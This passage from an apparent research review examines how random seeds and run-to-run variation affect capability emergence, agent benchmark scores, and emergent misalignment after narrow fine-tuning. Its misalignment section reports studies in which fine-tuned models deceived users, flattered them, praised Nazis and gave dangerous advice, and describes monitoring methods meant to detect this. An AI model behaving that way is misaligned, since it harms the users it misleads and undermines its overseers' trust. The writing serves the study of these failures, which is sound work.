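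Zhao and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on a grammatical task, again with 80 seeds per setting. The models had to turn statements into questions by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. English moves the main clause's auxiliary, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that moves the first auxiliary instead produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The question examples in training fitted both rules, so only the test could show which one a model had learned.

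The three-layer models' scores formed a single cluster around 70%, which means the models applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently. Here the larger models were more systematic, but the outcome of a single run was harder to predict.

### When skills appear in the Pythia models

These experiments look mainly at the end of training. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, asked when a skill appears, using the ten seeds at each of the five PolyPythias sizes. They tested four skills:

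- copying, where the model must finish the second copy of a string it has already seen
- in-context repetition, where it must complete a word with the ending that followed the same beginning earlier in the text
- pattern completion, where it must supply the next entry in a numbered list
- indirect object identification, where it must work out which of two people, such as John and Mary, a sentence refers to at the end

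The team counted a skill as learned if the model's final snapshot gave the correct next token the highest probability. They then searched for the earliest snapshot that did so.

Some of the smaller models never learned to copy, and those that did learned at very different times. All ten seeds learned to copy at both 160 million and 410 million weights. For all four skills, larger models learned earlier on average. Indirect object identification was the least reliable skill, and many seeds still lacked it in models with more than 100 million weights.

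The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then rose steeply between two neighbouring snapshots. Since probability is a continuous measure, this is evidence against the jump being an artefact of scoring. But after step 1,000 the snapshots are 1,000 steps apart, or about two billion tokens of training, so "abrupt" here means only that the rise happened within that interval.

Each skill was also tested on only one example. Baherwani and colleagues found that models learned to solve different examples of the same skill at different times. When they compared several examples of copying in the 410-million-weight models, they included only the seeds that solved all of them, and their results list seven of the ten seeds. So although all ten seeds solved one copying example, they may not all have learned to copy in general.

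### The link to attention patterns

The team then looked for what had changed inside the networks. For each token, an attention head assigns weights to the earlier tokens, and these weights form its attention pattern. The head uses the pattern to combine information from those tokens and passes the result on.

Two kinds of attention head can together continue a repeated string. Suppose the text contains "8 9" and later reaches another 8. The first head has already marked each token with the one before it, so the 9 is marked "after 8". The second head finds the token with that mark and copies it. Neither head is much use alone. In the model that Baherwani and colleagues show, two heads changed from nearly uniform attention patterns to patterns of these two kinds just as the model learned to copy.

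The team ran a patching test because timing alone does not establish a cause. They took the last snapshot before a skill appeared and the first one after, and gave both the same text. In the earlier snapshot, they replaced one head's attention pattern with the same head's pattern from the later snapshot and changed nothing else. They did this for each head separately, chose the 16 whose replacement most raised the probability of the correct token, and then replaced all 16 patterns at once. This recovered most of the later snapshot's performance.

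The rest of the earlier network could therefore already do its part of the job, but its heads did not attend to the right places. Using more heads gave a stronger effect, so the skill depended on several heads together. This evidence is weakened by the fact that the team selected the heads by their effect on the same example they used to measure the result. But in the 410-million-weight models, the important heads for two examples of copying overlapped by 23% on average, against about 5% for heads chosen at random, so the selection did not reflect noise alone.

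Text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues used artificial tasks that have one. In one task, each output bit depended on three of 16 input bits, and the network had to learn which three. The loss stayed flat for long periods, then dropped suddenly each time the network found the right inputs for another output bit. Networks trained from different seeds found these inputs in different orders and at different times.

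For the other task, the team trained four-layer transformers on successive rows of cellular automata like the elementary ones, but with four colours. Each example followed one of 256 rules, and the network had to infer the rule from the rows it had already seen. The loss fell smoothly with short rows, but stayed flat for longer before dropping as the rows got longer. With rows of 512 cells, no network made any progress in 10,000 steps.

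Next, the team biased the attention heads towards the three cells that determine each new colour. The flat period shrank to about 100 steps regardless of row length, and the networks could now learn the 512-cell task. Using more rules, or applying a rule several times between one visible row and the next, generally did not lengthen the flat period, though it could make the task harder to master afterwards. For these networks, the flat period had been long because they had to find the relevant cells among many irrelevant ones.

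A search of this kind would explain why the timing depends on the seed, since different starting weights start it in different places. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that larger models succeed sooner because each extra head is another chance to find the pattern. In support of this, adding heads improved performance on both of their artificial tasks. Adding layers did not always help, and networks with eight or 12 layers failed to learn the bit task, which a single layer could solve. Most of the automaton results are averages over three seeds, so they show what makes a pattern slow to find but not how much the waiting time varies between seeds.

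### Random skills and stable averages

These skills appeared at random times in the same PolyPythias models whose average accuracy was consistent from seed to seed. The two results are compatible because chance differences cancel out across many skills, just as they do across many questions. If a test depended equally on 400 independent skills, each learned by 60% of seeds, the standard deviation of the score between seeds would be about 2.4 percentage points, compared with 49 points if the test depended on one such skill.

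The final scores also do not show when a seed learned a skill. A seed that learns to copy at step 20,000 and one that learns at step 80,000 are equal on that skill by step 143,000. Most of the benchmark questions do not directly test the skills that Baherwani and colleagues chose.

Findings conflict on how random the timing is, and the answer probably depends on the skill. Van der Wal and colleagues drew on earlier studies of Pythia models to suggest that core functions appear at a consistent stage of training, roughly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, regardless of model size or seed. Baherwani and colleagues found that in-context repetition appeared early, even in small models, while copying varied much more. A forecast that works for one skill may therefore fail for another in the same training run.

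### Forecasting success and performance separately

When runs form two clusters, a forecaster should predict both the probability that a run will acquire the capability and how well it will perform if it does, for each model size. In the example with four sizes, the forecast for the third would be a 60% chance of a score near 90%. A single curve through the average scores would predict 54%, which is not close to the score of any run.

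Measuring the probability that a seed learns a capability takes many training runs, since six successes in ten runs leave a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 88%. A forecaster who measures this probability in small models has to assume that it will keep rising with model size in the same way.

Most recent forecasting methods predict something else. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits benchmark scores with a single curve,

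$$q \approx e^{-A/C^{\alpha}},$$

where $q$ is the success rate on the test, $C$ is the training compute, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to the data. This gives one value for each amount of compute and leaves no room for two clusters. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) comes closer by estimating how well the best models at a given level of compute perform. That resembles performance given success, but it doesn't give the chance of getting there, and its data come from models that differ in much more than their seeds.

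Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted when individual seeds would acquire induction, a capability that uses the same two kinds of head as copying. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings on an artificial language, and they acquired induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The first kind of head, which attends to the previous token, always formed first. Its timing predicted the order in which the seeds would acquire induction, with a correlation of 0.977 and a median warning of 975 steps. The training loss predicted the order equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning.

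Howe turned this into a forecast window 300 steps wide, whereas the earliest and latest seeds were 1,750 steps apart. He fixed the rule before testing it on new runs, and the window contained the right step in all ten runs of a wider model and nine of ten runs with a different language. Halving either the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the delay, so the rule would have failed under those changes. A revised rule, which put the first head's appearance at about 84% of the time to induction, passed a smaller test on five new runs.

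Howe also looked for false alarms in networks that could not learn induction, either because he had removed all repetition from their training data or because they had only one layer. The rule raised none at first. Then he designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful even without induction, and the rule gave a false alarm in all ten runs where induction was impossible. The false alarms disappeared when he also required early signs of copying behaviour.

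Howe's experiment is good evidence that the timing of one simple skill is predictable late in a run, though it comes from a single author working with very small models. All 30 ordinary runs acquired induction, and Howe built the failing runs on purpose, so the experiment could not show whether the method would identify an ordinary seed that was going to fail, which is harder to predict. The method also depends on knowing which internal change comes first, and nobody knows this for most capabilities.

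Nobody appears to have estimated the probability that a small model learns a capability, predicted that probability for a larger model, and checked the prediction by training the larger model with many seeds.

### Whether larger models make the problem disappear

If larger models almost always succeed, the randomness may matter only in a narrow range of sizes around each capability's threshold. Several results support this. In the counting task, the cluster of failed runs disappeared at the greatest widths and depths. Every Pythia model with at least 160 million weights solved the copying example. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that models with the same loss and the same mix of training data have similar capabilities, even when their architectures differ. A forecaster may therefore need only one curve for a capability far above its threshold.

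In the addition task, however, a cluster of runs still failed even at the largest sizes. In the grammatical task, three-layer models had one cluster and six-layer models had two, and some runs failed even with the training data most favourable to the correct rule. The failed runs had learned a different rule that also fitted the training examples, and extra capacity does not necessarily prevent this.

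Even a narrow range matters, because every new model is close to the threshold for some capabilities. People most want to forecast these capabilities, which the model has either just acquired or just missed. If each size in the four-size example had twice as many weights as the one before, the model would have to grow eightfold for the chance of success to rise from 10% to 90%. How quickly the chance rises in large models is unknown.

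Developers also can't easily tell which capabilities are near their thresholds. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), no theory yet predicts which tasks models will manage by getting larger and which require a change in their internal structure. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which fine-tuning on a task made the ability appear in smaller models than usual. If a developer's single run lacks a capability, another seed or a little more training may therefore produce it.

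## Broad misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on subjects absent from its new training data. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 Python programming requests with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws the users had not asked for. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. A model trained on secure code did not show these behaviours.

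Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Nobody planned it, so it is a good test of whether a forecaster could predict a change of character before training, and whether the change happens again when someone repeats the training.

Most later studies measure the effect by sampling many answers to open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second language model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fits human values and, separately, for how coherent it is. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for human values and above 50 for coherence, a threshold that excludes gibberish.

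*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions but only 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had registered in advance. They chose the eight afterwards because those questions brought out interesting behaviour, so 6% is the fairer estimate.

### Repeating the fine-tuning

The effect has been reproduced in GPT-4o. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained the model with three seeds on each of their datasets of insecure code or wrong advice, and all the datasets produced broad misalignment (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Schreiber and Goldstein also reproduced it. On the eight questions, 7.5% of their model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.2% for a model trained on secure code. This is well below the original 20%, but the gap could come from differences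 between the two teams' separately trained models or in how they may have scored the answers.

Open models gave more mixed results. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 of them on secure and insecure code, using two seeds. Each model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and a judge scored the completions from 0 to 10. The table shows how much lower the average score was after insecure code than after secure code, for the five models with a significant effect on at least one seed.

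| Model | Weights | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Six other models showed no effect with either seed, and the twelfth, which had results for only one seed, showed none either.

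Schreiber and Goldstein call the effect in the last three models inconsistent. This may overstate the influence of the seed, because one run can be statistically significant and another not even when they differ only by chance. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the reported p-values imply that the 0.95-point gap between seeds has a standard error of about 1.4. The first Llama run narrowly missed significance, at $p = 0.051$.

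Two seeds are also too few to show that a model is immune. If half of a model's fine-tunings produced the effect, a test with two seeds would miss it a quarter of the time. Two seeds also can't show whether the outcomes form two clusters, as Zhao and colleagues found for capabilities.

The second seed gave the larger effect in all five models. By chance, the same seed would give the larger effect in all five only about one time in 16. If the seed number gave every model the training examples in the same order, that order may have mattered, but this experiment is not enough to tell.

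The timing varied between seeds in one of the two consistent models. In Qwen3-235B, the last snapshot without a significant effect came at step 24 of 40 with one seed and at step 12 with the other. In DeepSeek-V3.1, it came at step 8 with both seeds. At these snapshots the models had already learned 75% to 100% of the coding task, so Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping early. But their test can miss a small effect, so some of these snapshots may already have been slightly misaligned.

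### Models and datasets

The dataset often matters more than the seed. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on seven datasets, with three seeds for each combination. They called a snapshot dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers were misaligned.

Three of the datasets were kept for testing. All 24 runs on two of these, risky financial advice and subtly wrong professional advice, became dangerous. The third, number sequences with sinister associations, was designed to cause misalignment but did not do so in these four models. Whether a run crossed the 6% line therefore depended on the dataset and not on the seed.

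Insecure code is one of the weaker datasets for producing broad misalignment. In this study, one Llama run gave 4.0% misaligned answers after training on insecure code, while another gave 29.2% after training on the wrong professional advice. Wang and colleagues likewise found more misalignment after training on wrong answers in eight fields, from health to car maintenance, than after training on insecure code. They attribute the difference to how they generated the wrong answers, not to anything special about code.

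Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect with both seeds only in models with more than 200 billion weights, and they suggest that it requires a minimum model size. That can hold only for some datasets, because all 12 models they trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned. The test partly explains the medical result, though, since its sentences about harm and human safety are close to what the models learned from the medical data.

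### Prompts and judges

Changing only the prompt can raise the rate of misaligned answers from almost zero to over 30%. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, with at least three seeds per mixture. On the standard questions, the average rate stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. The team then added an instruction to format each answer as a Python string, which made the prompts resemble the training data. In models trained on only 20% insecure code, this raised the rate to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1.

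The same pattern appeared after GPT-4o was trained on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, but none when the user was bored on a road trip. A developer who used only the standard questions would have forecast no misalignment.

The average over questions can hide opposite trends. With the Python instruction, the average rate rose with the share of insecure code, but on some questions the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. To check this, Dubiński and colleagues trained six seeds at three of the mixtures. The confidence intervals for the peak and the trough did not overlap, which rules out seed noise as the explanation here.

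The choice of judge also affects the reported rates. In *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), GPT-4o and two other language models scored the same answers. One of the two agreed closely with GPT-4o on which answers were misaligned, with a kappa of 0.90. The other had a kappa of 0.76 and classed fewer answers as misaligned. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) varied the score below which an answer counts as misaligned. This changed the rates, but the comparison between models before and after fine-tuning came out the same way across four models and three tasks. Comparisons within a study are therefore more reliable than comparisons of rates between studies.

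### Looking for a better solution at the same loss

Perhaps a model could learn the same narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for such a model by varying the learning-rate schedule, which sets the step size throughout training. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice, using schedules that shrank the step size smoothly, restarted it, or raised and lowered it in cycles.

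The team searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. The largest advantage in alignment score was 16 or 17 points out of 100 on a set of 24 questions. It shrank to about 2 points on 320 questions about harmful subjects, because the larger figure had mostly come from testing on too few questions.

Final training loss roughly predicted how misaligned this model would be on average. Across schedules, loss had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.84 with the scores on the 320 questions, and lower loss went with worse alignment. But the search covered one model and one dataset, and the team reported no repeats with different seeds. The search also didn't show whether the runs reached the same solution or several solutions that were all misaligned.

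### Predicting which questions will go wrong

Zhang and colleagues also predicted scores on individual questions. When a network reads a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The team recorded the activations for every test question in the original model, before any harmful training. They projected each question's activations $a_i$ onto 150 random directions $d_j$ and squared the results, which gave 150 features per question:

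$$x_{ij} = (a_i^\top d_j)^2.$$

The team fine-tuned the model, sampled many answers to each question, and had a judge score them for harmlessness. They then fitted a regression that predicts a question's average score from its 150 features, and tested it on questions left out of the fitting.

The features explained between 22% and 52% of the variation in scores between questions. On 1,414 everyday questions, guessing the average score every time gave a typical error of 26.5 points out of 100, and the best regression on the original model's activations reduced this to 19.7. When the team shuffled the scores among the questions 200 times, no shuffled version did as well.

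This is a forecast in the strict sense because the activations came from a model not yet trained on the harmful data, and the regression was fitted without the score of the question it was predicting. A prediction based on the final training loss does not qualify, because that loss is unknown until the run ends.

Even so, nobody could have made this forecast before the training. The regression was fitted to the same fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so a developer would first have to train the model and test it on some of the questions. To give advance warning, a regression fitted to one fine-tuned model would have to predict the scores of another, trained with a different seed or different data. Zhang and colleagues reported no such test. They did find that some questions tended to score better than others across models fine-tuned from the same original, although the pattern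 was not identical.

Forecasting from one model to another may be harder. Among the eight original questions, fine-tuning on insecure code most worsened answers to the one that offers the model a wish, both in GPT-4o and in a Qwen model built for programming. But answers to "I feel bored" worsened by about 17 points in the Qwen model and by less than 3 in GPT-4o. The two studies used different scoring instructions, which may explain part of this difference.

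### Warnings during training

Measurements during training can predict the misalignment rate more directly. Nghiem and colleagues identified seven directions in each model's activations that correspond to traits such as honesty and power-seeking. Every ten steps, they measured how far the activations had moved along these directions. They fitted a regression on four datasets and used it to estimate the misalignment rate on the three test datasets. The regression missed 1.8% of the dangerous snapshots and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones.

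In 20 of the 24 dangerous runs, the warning came at or before the snapshot where misaligned answers first exceeded 6%. A warning at the same snapshot avoids the need to sample and judge answers, but it leaves no time to act beforehand. Unlike the question-by-question forecast, this method worked on datasets that were not used to fit it, though Nghiem and colleagues warn that it may need to be recalibrated for a different model or training method.

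### The dispute over robustness

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Emergent Mirage* that the effect is brittle. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first phase produced misalignment, which disappeared after only 40 safe examples. It did not return in the third phase, as if the safe data had made the model resistant.

The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the third phase misaligned the model again, so the apparent resistance had come from the difference in length. A forecaster therefore needs to know about superficial features of a dataset, such as answer length, as well as whether its advice is good or bad.

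They also looked for a sudden change inside the model that an earlier study by Turner and colleagues had linked to the start of misalignment. At each step, they compared the direction in which a small set of added weights had been moving with the direction it moved next. The direction changed sharply around step 200 of the first phase, but the misalignment rate did not change then, and later phases had no similar sharp change. The comparison with the misalignment rate is weakened because the rates the paper cites come from a run with a larger set of added weights.

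This is evidence against using that signal as a warning, but not against the effect itself, which Rao and colleagues reproduced. It also doesn't show that seeds make the effect unpredictable. They used a single model and reported no repeats with different seeds, so the brittleness they found is sensitivity to data.

### Rates from a single seed

For *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (October 2026), Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned a Qwen model with 3 billion weights once on each of three harmful datasets. They tested the same three models on two sets of prompts:

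| Training data | Misaligned answers, 168 prompts | Misaligned answers, 9 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice | 26.8% | 38.9% |
| Risky financial advice | 34.5% | 50.7% |
| Extreme-sports recommendations | 27.3% | 41.7% |

These rates are high for a model far below the minimum size that Schreiber and Goldstein suggested. Changing the prompts raised each rate by 12 to 16 points. The models were the same, so seeds and training data cannot explain the increase. Selection probably explains at least part of it, because the nine prompts came from a collection for which the medical model had already produced a misaligned answer.

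The gap of 7.7 points between the financial and medical models on the 168 prompts is harder to explain. Each model gave 1,344 answers, so sampling noise is an unlikely cause. But if the rate had a standard deviation of 3 points between seeds, a gap this large between two runs would not be unusual. The financial data may be more harmful, or its one run may have come out worse than most. The financial model also did worst on the nine prompts, but this doesn't help separate the two explanations, because it is the same model.

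Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, have the same difficulty on a larger scale. They trained eight models on 13 datasets, with one seed for each of the 104 combinations, and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with almost the same overall rate of bad behaviour could differ greatly in which kinds they showed. The kinds of behaviour might therefore vary across seeds even when the overall rate does not.

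Most of the harmful datasets had a harmless counterpart with the same prompts, and Domingues and colleagues used the same seed for both. They argue that training randomness cannot explain the difference between the two resulting models. But a shared seed does not remove the influence of chance when the training data differ, and another seed might give a different result. Retraining even a few of the 104 combinations with new seeds would show how much of each behavioural profile comes from the data.

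## The same agent on the same task, repeated

Most users of a language model work with one fixed set of weights, so any variation they see arises while the model runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this variation by giving coding agents the same tasks ten times.

The tasks were the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. In each, an agent receives a real software project and a reported issue, and automated tests determine whether its change resolves the issue. An agent here is a model plus a scaffold, the program that gives the model instructions, runs its commands and returns the results. The team used three open models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned for coding) and the larger Devstral-2. They ran each model in two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and the fuller R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, zero and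 the developers' recommended setting for that model. Running each of the 12 configurations ten times on all 500 tasks gave 60,000 attempts, with about 31 tool calls each.

The best and worst of each configuration's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. At its recommended temperature of 1.0, DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent solved 31.4% of the tasks on average, but single runs ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%.

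The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At 1.5 points, two single-run scores of the same agent will differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time. A team that changes its agent, runs it once and sees a gain of 2 points has therefore learned little. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement $\Delta$ when the standard deviation is $\sigma$, each version needs about

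$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs, where 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% and 0.84 gives the 80% chance. That comes to 9 runs for an improvement of 2 points and 36 for an improvement of 1 point.

### Temperature zero

The scores varied just as much at temperature zero, even though the program then makes no random draws. Temperature zero did not reduce the standard deviation in any of the six combinations of model and scaffold, and in four of them the standard deviation was higher, though ten runs are too few to show that the increase is real.

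Repeated runs differ partly because batch size affects rounding, which gave Thinking Machines Lab 80 different texts about Richard Feynman. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, point out that an agent's tools and users can also respond differently each time. Bjarnason and colleagues did not separate the two causes. Repeating some of their runs on software that removes the batch effect would show how much variation the tools add.

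The team also located the first token at which two runs of the same task differed, counting from the end of the shared instructions. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median was token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature zero. For Qwen3-32B, it was token 9 at its recommended temperature of 0.6 and token 32 at zero. If the chance of a split were the same at every token, the DeepSWE-preview medians would put it at 13% with sampling and 1.2% without. The rate is lower without sampling because rounding can separate two runs only where the two most likely tokens are almost tied, while sampling can do so wherever several tokens are reasonably likely. But an agent writes thousands of tokens, so even the lower rate makes a split nearly certain.

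Setting the temperature to zero also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average, from 31.4% to 20.4% on nano-agent and from 34.4% to 19.2% on R2E-Gym. Devstral-2's average barely changed.

Bjarnason and colleagues give an example of how a split between runs can matter. Qwen3-32B, at temperature zero, had to make Paginator, a class in the web framework Django, easier to loop over. Two runs produced the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run then searched a single file and put its new method in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

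This pair shows that two runs can diverge at a trivial phrase and end with opposite results, but not that the phrase caused the difference, because thousands of later tokens could also have differed. Testing this would require restarting the agent many times from just after each phrase and comparing the success rates, and the paper reports no such test.

Most splits between runs don't change the outcome. Devstral-2's runs on nano-agent also separated early, but it solved 49.1% of the tasks in all five attempts and 23.8% in none. So on nearly three-quarters of the tasks, the five runs produced different text but the same result. The test result is a coarser description of a run than its text, and it is far more repeatable.

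### Five hundred unequal coins

Suppose DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent had the same 31.4% chance on every task, and the results were independent. A run would then be like 500 tosses of one biased coin, and its score would have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.314 \times 0.686}{500}} \approx 2.1 \text{ points}.$$

The observed spread was 1.0 points, less than half the predicted 2.1. Ten runs give only a rough estimate, but the 95% confidence interval, about 0.7 to 1.8 points, lies below 2.1. The observed spread was smaller than predicted in all 12 configurations.

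The reason is that tasks differ in difficulty. Two tasks with a 50% chance each give one success on average, but the total can be zero, one or two. A task that the agent always solves and another that it never solves also give one success on average, and the total never varies. The earlier formula for test scores across training seeds applies here too. In terms of the average $\bar p$ and the variance $V$ of the chances of success on $N$ tasks, it becomes

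$$\sqrt{\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p) - V}{N}}.$$

The more the chances differ between tasks, the larger $V$ is and the less the score varies between runs. For example, an agent that always solved 107 tasks, never solved 293 and had an even chance on the other 100 would average 157 successes, or 31.4%. Only the results on those 100 tasks would vary, so the number of successes would have a standard deviation of five, or 1.0 point.

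Repeated attempts show directly how the chance of success differs between tasks. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the R2E-Gym tasks on the first attempt. The table compares its results over five attempts with those expected if every task had the same chance of being solved.

| Result in five attempts | If every task had a 34.4% chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at least once | 87.9% | 52.9% |
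| Solved all five times | 0.5% | 15.5% |

The agent solved the remaining 187 tasks (37.4%) in some runs but not in others. To produce the overall average, it must have solved these about half the time. If we treat each of them as an independent fair coin flip and assume the results on all other tasks never change, the score should have a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The observed value was 1.5, so the results on different tasks must have been close to independent.

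Like the test scores of retrained models, the average is therefore repeatable even though many individual results are not. That does not help someone whose task is among the uncertain ones, because an agent that always scores between 32% and 37% overall can still fail that task half the time.

The small spread also applies only to these 500 tasks. An agent's score on new tasks of the same kind is harder to predict, because the choice of tasks adds to the variation between runs. If someone drew 500 new tasks from the same large pool and ran DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent once, each task would be an independent trial with a 31.4% chance of success, and the standard deviation of the score would be the full 2.1 points.

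Because attempts vary, retrying can raise the success rate when tests show which attempt succeeded. The largest gain was at temperature zero, where attempts still differed enough to raise Devstral-2's success rate on R2E-Gym from 35.4% on the first attempt to 60.3% within five.

### Stronger models and longer tasks

In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew SWE-bench Verified as a measure of capability. Its audit found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems and that many of the tests it examined rejected correct solutions. These faults are the same in every run, so they cannot explain why an agent's runs differ, but they could affect how much the scores differ. A memorised solution tends to work every time, and a test that no reasonable solution can pass fails every time, so both would make scores more repeatable. A test that accepts only some correct solutions could make scores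 less repeatable, because two equally good runs might get different results. The spread might therefore change on a sounder benchmark.

The models in the study were also weaker than the best of 2026, but newer models' results vary between runs too. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) ran leading models five times on engineering tasks that experts had written for unfamiliar codebases. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks and all five times on nine. GPT-6 Astra earned it at least once on 36 tasks and all five times on 15. Someone who can check several attempts and keep the best would do better with Claude Opus 5.5. Someone who gets one attempt might prefer GPT-6 Astra, although its overall share of perfect runs was slightly lower (23.4% against 26.6%).

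*ORAgentBench* (2026) reports a similar result for planning and optimisation problems. In three runs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 47 of 107 tasks at least once but only 14 every time. Of the 34 hardest tasks, it solved 11 at least once and one every time. One of the three runs was chosen because it was closest to the published averages, so the true variation may be somewhat larger.

| Agent | Attempts per task | Solved at least once | Solved every time | Share of solved tasks that it solved every time |
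|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym | 5 | 52.9% | 15.5% | 29% |
| Devstral-2 on nano-agent | 5 | 76.2% | 49.1% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 47 tasks | 9 tasks | 19% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 36 tasks | 15 tasks | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3 | 47 tasks | 14 tasks | 30% |

The last column shows that results still vary between attempts, even for more capable models. It can't be used to rank the models, because the tasks and numbers of attempts differ. Newer benchmarks are harder, so more of their tasks are near the limit of what the new models can do, where results are uncertain. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), which also tests coding agents, scores fell by a factor of two to three when agents had to succeed in all three attempts at a task instead of at least one.

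An agent's results can be consistent but poor. In *SWE-NFI* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve qualities of a program other than its function, one agent built on GPT-4.1 scored 0.0 in all five runs.

An agent's overall score can be steady even when its results on individual tasks vary widely. Of the models in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Claude Fable 5.1 varied most from run to run on individual tasks, with an average standard deviation of 16.9 points out of 100, yet its overall score was the steadiest, at ±0.4 points. Averaging across tasks cancels out much of the variation, but that may not fully explain the steadiness. The published counts imply a benchmark of roughly 80 to 140 tasks, and independent variation of 16.9 points on each would give the overall score a standard deviation of 1.4 to 1.9 points. Some of the steadiness was therefore probably luck, unless the ±0.4 is the uncertainty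 of the five-run mean, which would be smaller than the spread between runs.

Changes in individual results may not cancel out when one early mistake affects many of them. *WatchPoint* (2026) tested agents on web development at temperature zero, with about 20 tasks in each project. Between two runs, 11.5% of tasks changed between pass and fail for one model and 12.7% for another. In one project the score dropped from 30% to zero. That drop was among the most extreme in 50 projects, but it suggests that tasks in the same project can fail together. If so, the number of projects may matter more than the number of tasks, as with the grammatical patterns in BLiMP.

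Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to vary more, because each difference changes everything that follows, but they did not test this. *EvoWeb* (2026) comes closer to long work, since its agents handle ten requests in a row on the same web application and keep both the code and the conversation. Over three complete runs, the standard deviation of the overall grade was about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and 0.004 for Claude Fable 5. Grades for different model tiers were at least 0.05 apart, so the ranking of the tiers was fairly secure. The Fable 5 result shows that a long task need not produce a large spread, although with only three runs its true standard deviation could be as high as 0.03. None of these studies tests the prediction by comparing one agent on short and long versions of the same work.

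### Small differences within one forward pass

Several papers from 2026 describe language models as chaotic, but they study different processes, and evidence about one may not apply to another. A forward pass calculates probabilities for the next token from the text so far, and ends after a fixed number of layers. Generation repeats the forward pass for every token and can continue for hours.

For either process, the question is how fast a small difference grows. Farid defines the finite-time Lyapunov exponent over $K$ steps as

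$$\Lambda_K = \frac{1}{K}\log \sigma_{\max}\big(DF(u_{K-1})\cdots DF(u_0)\big).$$

Here $u_0, u_1, \ldots$ are the successive states of the system, and $DF(u)$ is the matrix of derivatives describing how a tiny change in state $u$ alters the next state. The product of these matrices gives the effect over all $K$ steps, and $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest factor by which this product can stretch a tiny change. With an exponent of 0.1, a difference of one part in a million reaches full size after about 138 steps.

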